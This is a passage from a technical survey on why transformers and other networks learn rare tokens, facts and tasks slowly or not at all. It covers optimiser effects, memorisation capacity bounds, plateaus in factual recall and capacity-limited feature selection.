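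Later work suggests that some of this failure to memorise is only temporary. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on lists of 1 to 32,768 tasks. On lists of intermediate length, the models first behaved like ridge regression and then specialised in the tasks on their list. They attribute this to a changing trade-off between accuracy and complexity, in which training favours the simple solution early and the more accurate one later. If the same trade-off applies to longer lists, a model that seems to have settled on ridge regression might only need more training.

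Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, reach a related conclusion with a small transformer on an artificial in-context task. They find that the parts of the network that memorise and the parts that generalise learn largely independently. The threshold depends on how the speed of memorising changes as the number of tasks grows, and can be explained without assuming the network lacks room to store them. Their theory also explains why in-context learning can appear and later fade. Neither study involves early alignment.

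### What remains unproved for attention

No theorem yet shows that a transformer able to fit its data can finish training at a positive loss. Boursier and Flammarion proved this for ReLU networks by following training to its end, but their proof depends on the kink in the ReLU function. Softmax attention is smooth, so the way ReLU units lose their coverage of directions does not carry over directly, though the GeLU experiments suggest that smoothness offers little protection at realistic widths.

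Attention models that can be solved exactly tend to be too simple for gradient descent to get stuck. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) derives the full course of training for one attention layer on in-context regression, after removing the softmax and merging the query and key matrices into one. The prediction is then linear in the trained weights, so the squared loss is convex and every stationary point is a global minimum. With $D$ input coordinates, $D(D+1)$ weights affect the prediction, or 420 for $D = 20$. Without weight decay, gradient descent will generally fit any set of fewer than $D(D+1)$ training sequences exactly, given enough time.

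Another gap is that Boursier and Flammarion proved their theorems about where training ends for squared error, whereas language models train on cross-entropy. They expect that classifiers can get stuck in the same way, since early alignment also occurs with the logistic loss, but they have not proved it. A linear classifier shows that training on the logistic loss can stop without fitting every example. When no linear boundary separates the two classes, the loss has its minimum at finite weights, where the gradients from the correctly labelled majority and the mislabelled few cancel. A network whose units had all collapsed onto one line could stop at such a minimum with its mislabelled examples unfitted.

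## How long does gradient descent take to learn rare tokens and facts?

Boursier and Flammarion's ReLU networks stop at a positive loss because no unit is left that could reduce the remaining errors. The loss on rare tokens and facts can look just as flat while gradient descent is still moving towards a fit. Its speed depends on how often the token or fact occurs, so the training run may end before it gets there. In simple cases we can calculate how long the loss stays flat.

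### One class and one number

Suppose a class makes up a share $p$ of the data, and the model has a single adjustable number for it, the margin $m$, which gives every example of the class a loss of $\log(1+e^{-m})$. The class then adds $p\log(1+e^{-m})$ to the average loss. Gradient descent with very small steps changes the margin at the rate $dm/dt = p/(1+e^m)$, where $t$ is the number of steps times the step size. Starting from $m=0$, the solution is

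$$m + e^m = pt + 1$$

The loss starts at 0.693 and reaches 0.5 when $m$ is about 0.43, at $t \approx 0.97/p$. This time is about 2 for a class with half the data ($p = 0.5$) and about 970 for a class with a thousandth of it ($p = 0.001$). At $t = 100$ the common class has a loss of 0.02, while the rare class is still at 0.67. Once the rare class reaches 0.5, its loss falls roughly as $1/(pt)$, and reaching 0.01 takes about a hundred times as long as reaching 0.5.

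Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient, so it moves every weight by the same amount. In this example $dm/dt = 1$ whatever $p$ is, so every class reaches a loss of 0.5 at $t = 0.43$ and 0.01 at $t = 4.6$.

The delay matters most when rare classes together make up much of the data. Suppose a model learned 50,000 tokens independently in this way, and their frequencies followed Zipf's law. At $t = 10{,}000$, the tokens with a loss still above 0.5 would account for about 35% of the text, and at $t = 100{,}000$ for about 15%. Each tenfold increase in training time would bring the loss below 0.5 for roughly another 20% of the text, so the average loss would fall slowly throughout training.

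### Rare words under gradient descent and Adam

In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024), Kunstner and colleagues argued that this is a main reason why Adam beats SGD on text. Their experiment with a small GPT-2 could not establish the cause alone, because text differs from photographs in many ways besides its uneven frequencies, so they also made the class frequencies in image data uneven.

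They started from about 50,000 handwritten digits in ten classes and added 10,240 new classes of five images each, made by copying digits and printing a barcode in the corner. Half of the images belonged to common classes and half to very rare ones. When they trained a convolutional network (a standard image architecture) on all the images, gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam made progress on both. On the barcoded images alone, both optimisers reached negligible error within 200 steps, so gradient descent stalled on these images only when much more common classes were also present.

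They found the same gap with a residual network and a vision transformer on a subset of ImageNet with Zipf-like class sizes, and with a linear classifier on random inputs. It also appeared when each step used the whole dataset, so random batching was not the cause. Sign descent did about as well as Adam, while momentum and rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed length each helped less. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also improved SGD, most consistently when the weight was one over the square root of the class frequency.

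Common classes limit how much a larger step size can speed up learning of rare ones. Kunstner and colleagues illustrate this with a separate quadratic loss for each class, weighted by the class frequency $\pi_k$. Each step of size $\alpha$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\alpha\pi_k$. If the most common class has a frequency of 0.1, a step size of 10 reaches its minimum in one step, and a step size above 20 makes it diverge. At a step size of 10, a class with a frequency of 0.0001 needs 693 steps to halve its distance from the minimum.

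Their theorem extends the one-number example to many classes, each with a single input that has its own coordinate. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss of class $k$ eventually falls as $1/(\pi_k t)$. Under sign descent, it falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on the class's frequency. The setting suits sign descent because each input lines up with one coordinate, and a single huge step of gradient descent would also solve it. In real models, inputs overlap, and huge steps would make the loss on the common classes unstable.

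The delay in learning rare classes appears when examples of the same class point in similar directions and so reinforce each other, as they do in the last layer of a language model. Uneven frequencies alone are not enough to cause it. If all examples are orthogonal, each is learned separately with a weight of $1/n$, and an example from a common class is learned no faster than a singleton. In a test with random inputs of this kind, gradient descent showed no slowdown on rare classes.

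When Kunstner and colleagues trained a linear model for longer, gradient descent had reduced the loss on every class by 10,000 steps. The loss on the rarest classes fell below its starting value only after about 1,000 steps. In the GPT-2 run, the loss on the rarest tenth of the data was still higher after 15,000 steps than at the start. The loss on rare tokens rises at first because the model learns the overall token frequencies. A model that gives all 50,608 tokens equal probability has a loss of 10.8 on each, while a model that has learned only the overall frequencies has a loss of 13.8 on a token that makes up a millionth of the text.

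### Adam can settle below the true frequency

Adam reduces the delay, but it can also leave rare tokens' predicted probabilities permanently too low. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) analyses the output layer of a language model, which applies a softmax to one score per token. When some other token comes next, the gradient pushes token $i$'s score down by an amount proportional to token $i$'s predicted probability, which is tiny for a rare token. When token $i$ comes next, the gradient pushes its score up by a much larger amount. Under SGD, the pushes balance when the predicted probability equals the token's frequency.

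Adam divides each push by a running average of the size of recent gradients. That average jumps when the token occurs and then decays until the next occurrence, so Adam shrinks the upward push the most and divides the downward pushes by smaller and smaller numbers. As a result, the upward and downward pushes balance at a probability below the token's true frequency.

Kar solves this exactly for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, when the token turns up at regular intervals. For long gaps, the final probability divided by the true frequency approaches

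$$\rho(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2(e^{\kappa/2}-1)}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1-\beta_2}{qB}$$

Here $q$ is the token's frequency, $B$ is the number of tokens in a batch, and $\beta_2$ sets how slowly old values fade from the running average. For a token that appears once every 100 steps, the model's predicted probability ends at about 97% of the true frequency with $\beta_2 = 0.999$, but at about 22% with $\beta_2 = 0.95$. At $\kappa = 10$ it ends at 3.4%, which adds about 3.4 to the loss each time the token appears. Smaller steps don't help, because they shrink the upward and downward pushes equally.

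Sign descent does worse because it lowers a token's score by a full step in every batch that lacks the token, so the score of any token that occurs in fewer than half of the batches keeps falling. This is compatible with the theorem that sign descent learns all classes equally fast, because the theorem assumes that the input determines the label and that every step uses all the data. Kar's model has no input, so all tokens compete for the same probability, and most of them are missing from each batch. In real text, the context sometimes determines the next token and sometimes leaves several tokens possible.

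Kar also trained a small network on sequences from a known random process, which allows measuring its excess loss over the best possible model. The table's rare tokens are those expected fewer than 0.05 times per batch. Their probabilities are geometric averages, given relative to the tokens' frequency in the training data.

| Optimiser | Predicted probability of rare tokens / frequency | Excess loss |
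|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.80 | 0.094 |
| AMSGrad, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | 0.87 | 0.124 |
| Adam, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ | 0.94 | 0.159 |
| Adam, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | 0.07 | 0.228 |

AMSGrad replaces the running average with the largest value it has reached, so the divisor stops changing and the bias disappears. SGD has no bias in theory, so its 0.80 reflects unfinished training. Adam with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ is almost unbiased and still does worse than SGD, so the bias does not explain all of the excess loss. Each training pair appeared about ten times, so overfitting may explain part of the difference.

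When tokens arrived at random intervals, the bias at large $\kappa$ was worse than the formula predicts. A model with no context, trained with RMSProp, assigned tokens with $\kappa$ near 5 a probability about 3% of their true frequency, while the formula predicts 22%. Whether the effect matters in large language models is untested. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and a million tokens per batch, $\kappa$ exceeds 1 only for tokens rarer than one in 20 million. With 4,096 tokens per batch, it exceeds 1 for tokens rarer than about 12 per million, so the effect is more likely to appear in fine-tuning with small batches.

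### How seldom a rare token's embedding changes

The output layer receives a gradient for every token at every step, but a token's input embedding, the vector that represents it as it enters the model, receives one only when the token is in the batch. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often that happens over 200 billion training tokens, using token frequencies from the WikiText-103 corpus. At 16,384 tokens per batch, the run takes about 12 million steps. The rarest token accounts for about eight in every billion tokens, so its input embedding should receive about 1,660 updates.

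The paper lists 1.66 billion updates for the most common tokens, but that is the number of times they occur. These tokens appear more than a hundred times in every batch, and their embeddings change only once per step, so they receive about 12 million updates. That is about 7,000 times as many as the rarest token receives, whereas the published figures imply a ratio of a million. The paper's comparison of total gradient size assumes SGD. Adam rescales gradients, so the comparison does not show how far the embeddings move in practice.

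Researchers found that in a language model with a billion parameters, the embedding vectors of rare tokens got shorter during training, while those of common tokens grew. They take this as a sign that the rare tokens are under-trained. Weight decay could have the same effect, because it shortens vectors that seldom get an update.

Their remedy is to add embedding tables that every layer can look up by token, so that each occurrence of a token updates several vectors. Adding eight tables reduced the loss on unseen text by 0.70 (9%) for the rarest tenth of tokens and by 0.07 (2.4%) for the most common tenth. The tables also give the model more parameters, so we can't attribute the whole gain to more frequent updates.

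### Muon and the rare facts

Muon, an optimiser from 2024, splits each weight matrix's accumulated gradient into independent directions, each with a strength (its singular value), and sets all the strengths to 1 before taking the step. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* why this should help with rare facts. A weight matrix can store facts as a sum of terms, each linking the vector for a question to the vector for its answer. The gradient then contains one term per fact, multiplied by how often the fact occurs. If two facts have frequencies of 0.09 and 0.001, gradient descent's update for the first is 90 times as large as for the second, while Muon's updates for the two are about equal.

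One experiment tested a 160-million-parameter transformer with questions about more than 200,000 invented people, whose frequencies in the training data followed a power law. The model reached near-perfect accuracy on the most common people with SGD, Adam and Muon. It did poorly on rare people with SGD and better with Adam. With Muon, it learned them faster than with Adam and more evenly across frequencies.

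A further experiment on web text tested which weights benefit from Muon. After 10,000 steps, the validation loss was 3.92 with Adam on all weights and 3.57 with Muon on all the attention and feed-forward weights. It was 3.89 with Muon on only the query and key matrices, and 3.59 with Muon on only the value, output and feed-forward matrices. Nearly all the gain therefore comes from the value, output and feed-forward matrices, which other research has identified as where transformers store facts.

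Their theorem covers a single matrix that stores $K$ facts, where one group of facts is more common than the other and all the vectors are at right angles to each other. It considers one training step, large enough for the best-learned fact to reach a probability of $1-\epsilon$. With Muon, the worst-learned fact reaches almost the same probability. With gradient descent, if 20% of the facts make up 80% of the data, the worst-learned fact has a probability of order $K^{-15/16}$ for a fixed $\epsilon$, which is hardly better than the $1/K$ from guessing at random.

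Sign descent, their stand-in for Adam, learns facts evenly if each fact occupies its own coordinates, but for some overlapping vectors the worst-learned probability shrinks as $K^{-0.3}$. The 2024 theorem's result that sign descent learns at a rate independent of frequency therefore depends partly on its choice of inputs. Wang and colleagues also found in their simulations that the gap between facts first widens and then closes as the loss falls, including under gradient descent, so this gap too reflects how fast the facts are learned. Muon would not necessarily remove the bias that Kar describes, because developers usually train the output layer with Adam even when they use Muon for the rest.

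### Rare features in an attention layer

*In-Context Convergence of Transformers* (Huang, Cheng and Liang, 2023) also analyzes this delay theoretically, for a single softmax attention layer trained on in-context regression. Each prompt contains many pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ from a new linear function, followed by a query. Every $x_i$ is one of $K$ fixed orthogonal vectors, called features. One dominant feature makes up a constant share of the tokens, and each of the others makes up a share of order $1/K$. The layer answers correctly if it attends only to the tokens with the same feature as the query and copies their value.

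All tokens start with equal attention. For a query with the dominant feature, a constant share of the attention is already in the right place, and the number of steps needed to bring the error to within $\epsilon$ of its minimum is at most of order $\log(\epsilon^{-1/2})/(\eta\epsilon)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. This does not depend on $K$. For a rare feature the bound is of order

$$\frac{K^2\log K}{\eta} + \frac{K\log(K\epsilon^{-1/2})}{\eta\epsilon}$$

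The proof divides the learning of a rare feature into four phases. In the first, the layer reduces the attention that rare queries give to the dominant tokens, because those tokens cause most of the error. Their attention score falls by about $\frac{1}{2}\log K$, which cuts their share of the attention to order $1/\sqrt{K}$, or about a tenth with $K = 100$ features. In the second phase, the score for the matching tokens starts to grow faster than the dominant tokens' score falls. In the third, the matching score grows rapidly until the matching tokens hold a constant share of the attention. In the fourth, the error converges.

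The times in the theorem are upper bounds, which alone don't prove that rare features take longer, but the update rule shows that they do. Only about one prompt in $K$ has a given rare feature as its query, and in those prompts the matching tokens start with about $1/K$ of the attention. The matching score therefore grows at first by at most on the order of $\eta/K^2$ per step. Huang and colleagues also prove the same bound when all $K$ features are equally common, so the dominant feature does not slow the rare ones, at least in the order of the bound.

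This model eventually learns every rare feature. Queries with different features train separate attention scores, so the common queries cannot stop the model from learning the rare ones. In Sakamoto and Sato's model, however, the correctly labelled majority can prevent the mislabelled examples from being fitted.

The theorem requires prompts whose length grows as a power of $K$, so even features that are rare as queries occur many times in every prompt. It does not cover a feature that occurs once in the whole training set.

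### The relation first, the fact later

The structure of factual questions produces a plateau even when all the facts are equally common. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, study sequences that contain a subject (such as France), a relation (such as "capital") and irrelevant tokens, from which the model has to predict the answer. There are $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, and each relation has its own set of up to $D$ possible answers.

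They analyse one attention layer without the softmax, trained by gradient descent with very small steps from small weights. They prove that if there are many more subjects than relations, then at some point in training the model's prediction is close to the distribution of answers for the given relation, while the weights for subjects are still close to their starting values. Asked for the capital of France, the model would spread its probability over the capitals of all the countries. If the $D$ possible answers are equally common, its loss at that point is $\log D$. They also prove that the loss eventually goes to zero, but neither theorem gives the length of the plateau.

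The model learns the relation first because each relation occurs more often than each subject. In the paper's experiment with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 answers per relation, each relation is in a quarter of the sequences and each subject in a sixteenth. The loss started at $\log 32$, or 3.47, when the model treated all answers alike, plateaued at $\log 8$, or 2.08, and then fell to zero. With 4 relations and 8 answers per relation, the theorem would need at least 128 subjects, so the plateau appears well outside the range the theorem covers. It also appeared with softmax attention and random token vectors.

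This loss floor is temporary because the model has room for every fact. Nichani and colleagues also prove that a model too small to store them all has a permanent floor.

### The plateau in synthetic biographies

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports the same sequence in a full transformer with eight layers and 44 million parameters, trained with a version of Adam. The training texts are biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as birthplace, university and employer. The wording varies, and the tests ask about each person using sentence patterns the model has not seen for that person, so reciting a training sentence does not help. A model that has learned how common each attribute value is, but nothing about individuals, has a loss equal to the entropy of the distribution of those values.

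The network reached that level very early and then plateaued. It began to learn which attributes belong to which person only after the plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Zucchet and colleagues take this as support for a statistical explanation, that a model has to see several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the attributes are particular to that person. But slow optimisation would produce a similar pattern. In the one-number example the learning time is proportional to $1/p$, and with $N$ equally common people each has frequency $p = 1/N$, so the time would grow in proportion to $N$.

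The attention weights do change during the plateau. To predict a birthplace, the model has to attend to the name, and the feed-forward layers have to connect the name with the place. If the model attends elsewhere, the error signal from a wrong prediction reaches irrelevant tokens and does little to store the fact. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by saving one model's attention weights at various points in training, then training a second model from scratch with the saved weights in place of its own.

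The second model learned faster when the saved weights came from later in the plateau, and it had no plateau when they came from after it. Weights saved after 500 or 1,000 steps worked worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage the first model attends mainly to the words that identify the type of attribute, which is enough to predict how common each value is. Because the second model had no more data about each person than the first, these results suggest that much of the plateau is the time needed to learn to attend to the names.

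Once the attention works for some people it works for others, so how often the common people appear affects how soon the model can learn the rare ones. Zucchet and colleagues made the $i$-th most common person appear with a frequency proportional to $i^{-a}$, where $a = 0$ makes everyone equally common and $a = 1$ is Zipf's law. In runs of 16,000 steps, the plateau was shortest with $a$ between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of the number of people. More uneven data lengthened the plateau, probably because the model overfitted to a few individuals.

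After the plateau, the uneven data became a disadvantage. The model learns a person's attributes faster the more often that person appears, so the rarest people determine how long it takes to learn everyone, and equal frequencies are best in this phase. The best fixed distribution was more uneven when there were more people or fewer training steps, because the plateau then took up more of the run.

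Training first on a subset of the people and then on all of them equally left the model with more knowledge than any fixed distribution did, especially when the population was large. The length of the first stage was set in advance, and the task contained only biographies, so it is unclear whether the same schedule would shorten plateaus in training on ordinary text.

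## Does a transformer's size decide which rare examples it can learn?

The models in these experiments could mostly learn the rare words and people with more training or a better optimiser. But a model can also be too small for its data, and then some loss remains however long it trains. Whether that loss comes from rare examples depends on how much a transformer of a given size can store and what gradient descent leaves out when the data doesn't all fit.

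### How many parameters the labels need

Take any $N$ input sequences of $n$ tokens each, and give them any labels. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, proved that a transformer can reproduce all the labels with surprisingly few parameters:

$$\text{one label per sequence: } \tilde{O}(\sqrt{N}), \qquad\qquad \text{one label per token: } \tilde{O}(\sqrt{nN})$$

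The tilde hides logarithmic factors. Predicting the next token after a text involves one label per sequence. With one label per sequence, the length of the text hardly affects the number of parameters needed, and every transformer needs at least order $\sqrt{N}$ of them. For one label per token, the proof of a matching lower bound covers only transformers that use hardmax, which puts all the attention on the highest-scoring token. Whether softmax could do better is an open problem.

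For a million sequences, the construction uses about $\sqrt{N}$, or a thousand, parameters, each with about $\sqrt{N}$ bits of precision. It needs that much precision because a million yes-or-no labels can take $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ different patterns, so storing them takes a million bits. Real networks train with 16 or 32 bits per number. At 32 bits, a million random labels need at least 31,250 parameters, and at any fixed precision this minimum grows in proportion to $N$.

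The construction needs only one attention layer, which just averages its inputs. A feed-forward network first turns each token into a number, chosen so that the totals differ between sequences. The attention layer averages these numbers, giving each sequence a distinct value, and a second feed-forward network maps that value to the label. Because an average ignores order, the theorem requires sequences that have the same tokens in a different order and end in the same token to have the same label. Distinct token vectors must also be a minimum distance apart. Most of the parameters are in the feed-forward layers that produce the labels.

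A model needs many more parameters to match next-token probabilities than to pick one label, because the number required grows with the number of contexts times the size of the vocabulary. Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024) derived this by counting in the first version of their paper, *Upper and lower memory capacity bounds of transformers for next-token prediction*. For each context, a distribution over $\omega$ tokens has $\omega-1$ free numbers, and a model cannot match more free numbers than it has parameters.

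They also proved that a one-layer transformer with $m$ feed-forward units can handle at least $m$ contexts, even if each token's embedding is a single number. Their model computes the next-token scores directly from the feed-forward units. A standard transformer computes them from a vector with $d$ coordinates, where $d$ is the embedding dimension. Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre (2025) proved in *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* that when $d$ is below $\omega-1$, there are next-token distributions that such a model cannot match, however many layers it has. Its loss on those distributions always stays above the entropy by at least a fixed amount.

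This floor disappears if every context has a single right continuation, and two coordinates are then enough. When the output vectors of all the tokens lie on a circle, a context vector that points at the right token gives it the highest score, and lengthening that vector pushes the token's probability towards 1. A narrow model can therefore have room for every fact in a list and still be unable to match the exact odds between several plausible words.

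### Storing examples in attention alone

Other theorems remove the feed-forward layer to find out how much an attention layer can store. Mahdavi, Liao and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers*, proved that one layer with $H$ heads (parallel copies of the attention computation) can fit at least

$$H\,(\min(n, d_h)-1)+1$$

examples, where $d_h$ is the dimension of each head's queries and keys, and the context length $n$ is smaller than the embedding dimension. Their proof adds heads one at a time and makes each responsible for a new batch of $\min(n,d_h)-1$ examples. The difficulty is that a new head also changes the output on the earlier examples. Making its scores on those examples very large saturates the softmax, so that its attention there stays fixed whatever the rest of its weights do.

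Dana and colleagues removed the limit on the context length and raised the guarantee to $Hd_h + d$ examples. With eight heads of dimension 64, an embedding dimension of 64 and contexts of 32 tokens, the older guarantee covers 249 examples and the newer one 576.

Both are lower limits on what suitable weights could store. When Mahdavi and colleagues trained the layer, the share of random labels it fitted rose linearly with the number of heads, and making $d_h$ larger than $n$ brought no further gain, as their formula predicts. Dana and colleagues trained attention-only models on all 2,500 pairs from a vocabulary of 50 tokens, each pair with one correct continuation. With 20 heads of dimension 10 and an embedding dimension of 10, the formula guarantees 210 pairs, or about 10% accuracy. The trained models did better than the guarantee, and their accuracy grew with the square of the head dimension,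 while the guarantee grows only linearly.

### What a trained transformer stores

Gradient descent can come close to the capacity limits on small problems. Madden and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on between 100 and 1,000 children's stories, cut to ten tokens each, which gave 377 to 2,637 distinct contexts. They recorded the smallest model whose training loss came within 1% of the entropy. Its parameter count rose roughly in proportion to the number of contexts, as in their theorem. They tried only eight sizes, each with twice as many feed-forward units as the last, so they located the minimum size only roughly.

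For larger sets of facts, the size a transformer needs depends heavily on how researchers train it. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* used facts with a subject, a relation and a randomly chosen object, and searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that got every object right. When the search tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as earlier studies had, the necessary width grew as about $N^{0.75}$ for $N$ facts, so the number of weights outside the embedding table grew faster than the number of facts.

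Tuning the weight decay and the learning-rate schedule as well changed the picture. The width now grew with the logarithm of $N$:

$$d_{\min} \approx 2.76\,\ln(N+81) - 10.1$$

Increasing the number of facts from 1,560 to 49,920 raised the necessary width from about 10 to 19. Under the $N^{0.75}$ rule, the width would have grown by a factor of 13.

Random batches also disrupted training, because an occasional unlucky draw made the loss jump and the model needed many more batches to recover. This happened even in a run with 1,500 facts and a width of 95, about nine times the width that was enough for 1,560 facts. The experiments therefore used the whole dataset for every update and ran for up to 40,000 updates. Close to the minimum width, training was so slow that a shorter run would have made a large enough model look too small.

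The required width grows only logarithmically with the number of facts, but the total number of parameters grows much faster. Each subject in these datasets has its own token, so the embedding table grows with the number of facts, and at 49,920 facts it holds 99% of all the parameters. The models stored between 2.0 and 2.2 bits per total parameter at every size from 1,560 facts upwards. A further experiment kept 9,216 facts but spread them over fewer tokens. A width of 6 was enough for 9,216 subjects and one relation, while 96 subjects and 96 relations required a width of 45. These two models have about 56,000 and 34,000 parameters, and stored 2.2 and 1.8 bits per parameter respectively. The total number of parameters is therefore a better guide than width to what the model can store.

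The number of stored facts grew less than proportionally with depth. At a width of 8, one layer stored 730 facts and sixteen layers stored 4,850, with the same number of updates. The deeper models used most of the 40,000 updates, so a longer run might have raised their totals.

In one dataset, fact frequencies followed Zipf's law, so that in the largest version the most common of 12,480 facts appeared 12,480 times in each batch and the rarest appeared once. The width needed to fit every fact scaled much as it did when all facts were equally common. Rarity therefore required little or no extra capacity when the model had room for every fact and trained on each one at every step. Neither condition holds for a language model, which has far more to learn than it can store and may train for thousands of batches between two occurrences of a fact.

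### Which features a model keeps when it lacks room

The usual formula for how loss depends on size already suggests that small models miss something for good. It gives the loss of a model with $N$ parameters after training on $D$ tokens as

$$L(N,D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{0.46}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.51}}$$

Even with unlimited data, the size term $A/N^{0.46}$ remains. If we split a fixed amount of computation optimally between model size and data, the data term is about 0.9 times the size term. A model more than about four times larger, trained this way on a finite amount of data, should therefore beat the small model trained on infinite data. The formula comes from finite runs and may not hold for unlimited data, and it doesn't show what the small model misses.

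*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) answers that question exactly for a simple model. The data is a mixture of regression tasks, and task $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$. Each task depends on its own set of features, and all features are directions in the input space at right angles to one another. The target has one number per feature, equal to the input's coordinate along that feature multiplied by $\sqrt{\lambda_{k,j}}$, where $\lambda_{k,j}$ is the strength of feature $j$ in task $k$.

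A linear map shared by all tasks compresses the input into $N$ numbers, where $N$ is the network's width. Each task then has its own linear output layer. The input includes the task's identity, so the network doesn't have to infer it.

Leaving out a feature adds exactly its strength to the loss of its task. Since the average loss weights each task by its frequency, leaving out feature $j$ of task $k$ adds

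$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

to the average. Huang and colleagues call this the feature's utility. A network of width $N$ has the lowest average loss when it keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility. If it keeps $n_k$ features of task $k$, the loss on that task is

$$\ell_k = \sum_{j>n_k}\lambda_{k,j}$$

This is a loss floor that does not depend on training time. It is also the global minimum of the average loss, so ending there is not a failure of gradient descent.

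Suppose two tasks have frequencies of 0.95 and 0.05, and each has six features with strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and 1/36. A feature's utility is its task's frequency times its strength, so the common task's features have utilities of 0.95, 0.2375, 0.1056, 0.0594, 0.038 and 0.0264. The rare task's strongest feature has a utility of 0.05, which ranks fifth overall, and its second-strongest has 0.0125, which ranks eighth.

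| Width | Common features kept | Rare features kept | Loss on common task | Loss on rare task | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.07 | 1.49 | 0.139 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.089 |
| 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.025 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.012 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At width 4 the network has learned nothing about the rare task, and its loss there is the same as if it always predicted zero. Replacing the common task's fourth feature with the rare task's first would cut the rare task's loss by 1 and raise the common task's loss by only 1/16. But the average loss would still go up, because the common task's weighted increase, $0.95/16 = 0.0594$, is more than the rare task's weighted decrease, $0.05$.

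The same width would be enough if the rare task were slightly more common, because its first feature ranks fourth once the task's frequency exceeds 1/17, or about 5.9%. Huang and colleagues similarly argue that adding more examples of a task to the training data may be a more efficient way to teach it than building a larger model.

A fairly common task also has low utilities if its signal is spread over many weak features, so a small network may learn a simple rare task before it learns the finer details of a complex common one.

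### Why common data undoes what the network learned from rare data

The theorem describes the best solution for each width but not how training gets there or what happens between two occurrences of a rare task. Huang and colleagues first bound how strongly the common tasks move the weights. Let $\delta$ be the total utility of the common features that the network does not yet represent, and $\mu_1$ the highest utility of any common feature. The gradient from the common tasks then has length at most

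$$2\sqrt{\mu_1\,\delta}$$

In the example, a width-4 network that has learned four common features has $\delta = 0.064$, so the limit is 0.49. At width 7 the network can represent all six common features and one rare feature. Then $\delta = 0$, and the common task no longer moves the weights.

An upper limit does not prove that small networks feel a strong pull. In fact the common gradient is also zero at width 4 once the network has settled exactly on the four strongest common features. The difference appears when a batch of rare data disturbs that solution. Suppose the batch turns the direction that represents the weakest common feature by an angle $\theta$ towards the rare feature. The average loss changes by

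$$(\mu_N - \pi_r\lambda_r)\sin^2\theta$$

where $\mu_N$ is the utility of that weakest feature and $\pi_r\lambda_r$ the utility of the rare one. At width 4 the bracket is $0.0594-0.05$, which is positive, so further training turns the direction back. At width 5 the weakest common feature has a utility of 0.038, the bracket is negative, and training continues until the rare feature has taken its place.

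How much of the rare signal remains depends on the gap between rare examples. Huang and colleagues analyse a network with a single unit and two tasks of equal strength. Near the common solution, each update on common data multiplies the unit's angle towards the rare feature by about $1-2\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. After $G$ updates, about $e^{-2\eta G}$ of the angle remains. With $\eta = 0.01$, that is 14% after 100 updates and about two billionths after 1,000, so after the longer gap the network has to learn the rare feature from scratch. With two units, each can learn one task, which stops the interference.

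This differs from how gradient descent slowly learns rare words and facts, where each occurrence adds a little to the gains from earlier ones. Here, updates on common examples erase the gain before the next occurrence, so training longer on the same mixture only repeats the same gain and loss.

### Tests of the regression model

Huang and colleagues trained such networks with Adam on 32 tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks got new random inputs at every step, so there was no fixed training set to memorise. The loss on each task matched the formula across widths and several power laws. When each task had only one feature, a network of width $N$ should have learned the $N$ most common tasks and no others. The trained networks did this, to within the spacing of the widths they tried.

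Training was extended from 100,000 to 1 million steps at six widths between 8 and 256 to check whether the small networks only needed more time. Tasks that the formula assigned to a given width reached a low loss within the original run. Loss on the other tasks stayed close to that of a constant prediction and showed no downward trend over the extra 900,000 steps. Together with the theorem, this result is much better evidence that the loss has a permanent floor than a flat curve alone would be.

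Another experiment changed the timing of the rarest task but not its frequency. The task was withheld for $G$ steps, then one batch included enough extra examples to make up for the gap. With $G = 1{,}280$ and a frequency of 0.06%, about 390 of the 512 examples in that batch came from the rare task. In narrow networks, the shared layer picked up the rare features after each such batch and lost them before the next. Wider networks kept much of the gain and built on it.

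At every width, the network ended up with less of the rare task when the gaps between rare examples were longer, but the drop was far steeper in narrow networks. Utility alone therefore doesn't determine how much of the rare task a network ends up with. Its formula depends only on long-run frequencies, but the spacing of rare examples can change the result even when their number stays the same.

### Rare tasks in OLMo language models

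The same group tested the idea on real text. They trained five OLMo models, whose architecture and training code are open, on up to 210 billion tokens. They label the sizes 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B, though the parameter counts run from 7 million to 4.7 billion. They mixed the text with examples of two invented tasks that ordinary text is unlikely to contain.

Both tasks use 100 random vocabulary tokens, each standing for a number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two tokens come first and a third shows whether the first number is smaller than the second. In the modular addition task, the third token is the sum of the two numbers, with 100 subtracted if the sum reaches 100. Half of the 10,000 possible pairs are used for training and the other half for testing, so a model can do well on the test only by working out the hidden order or the addition rule.

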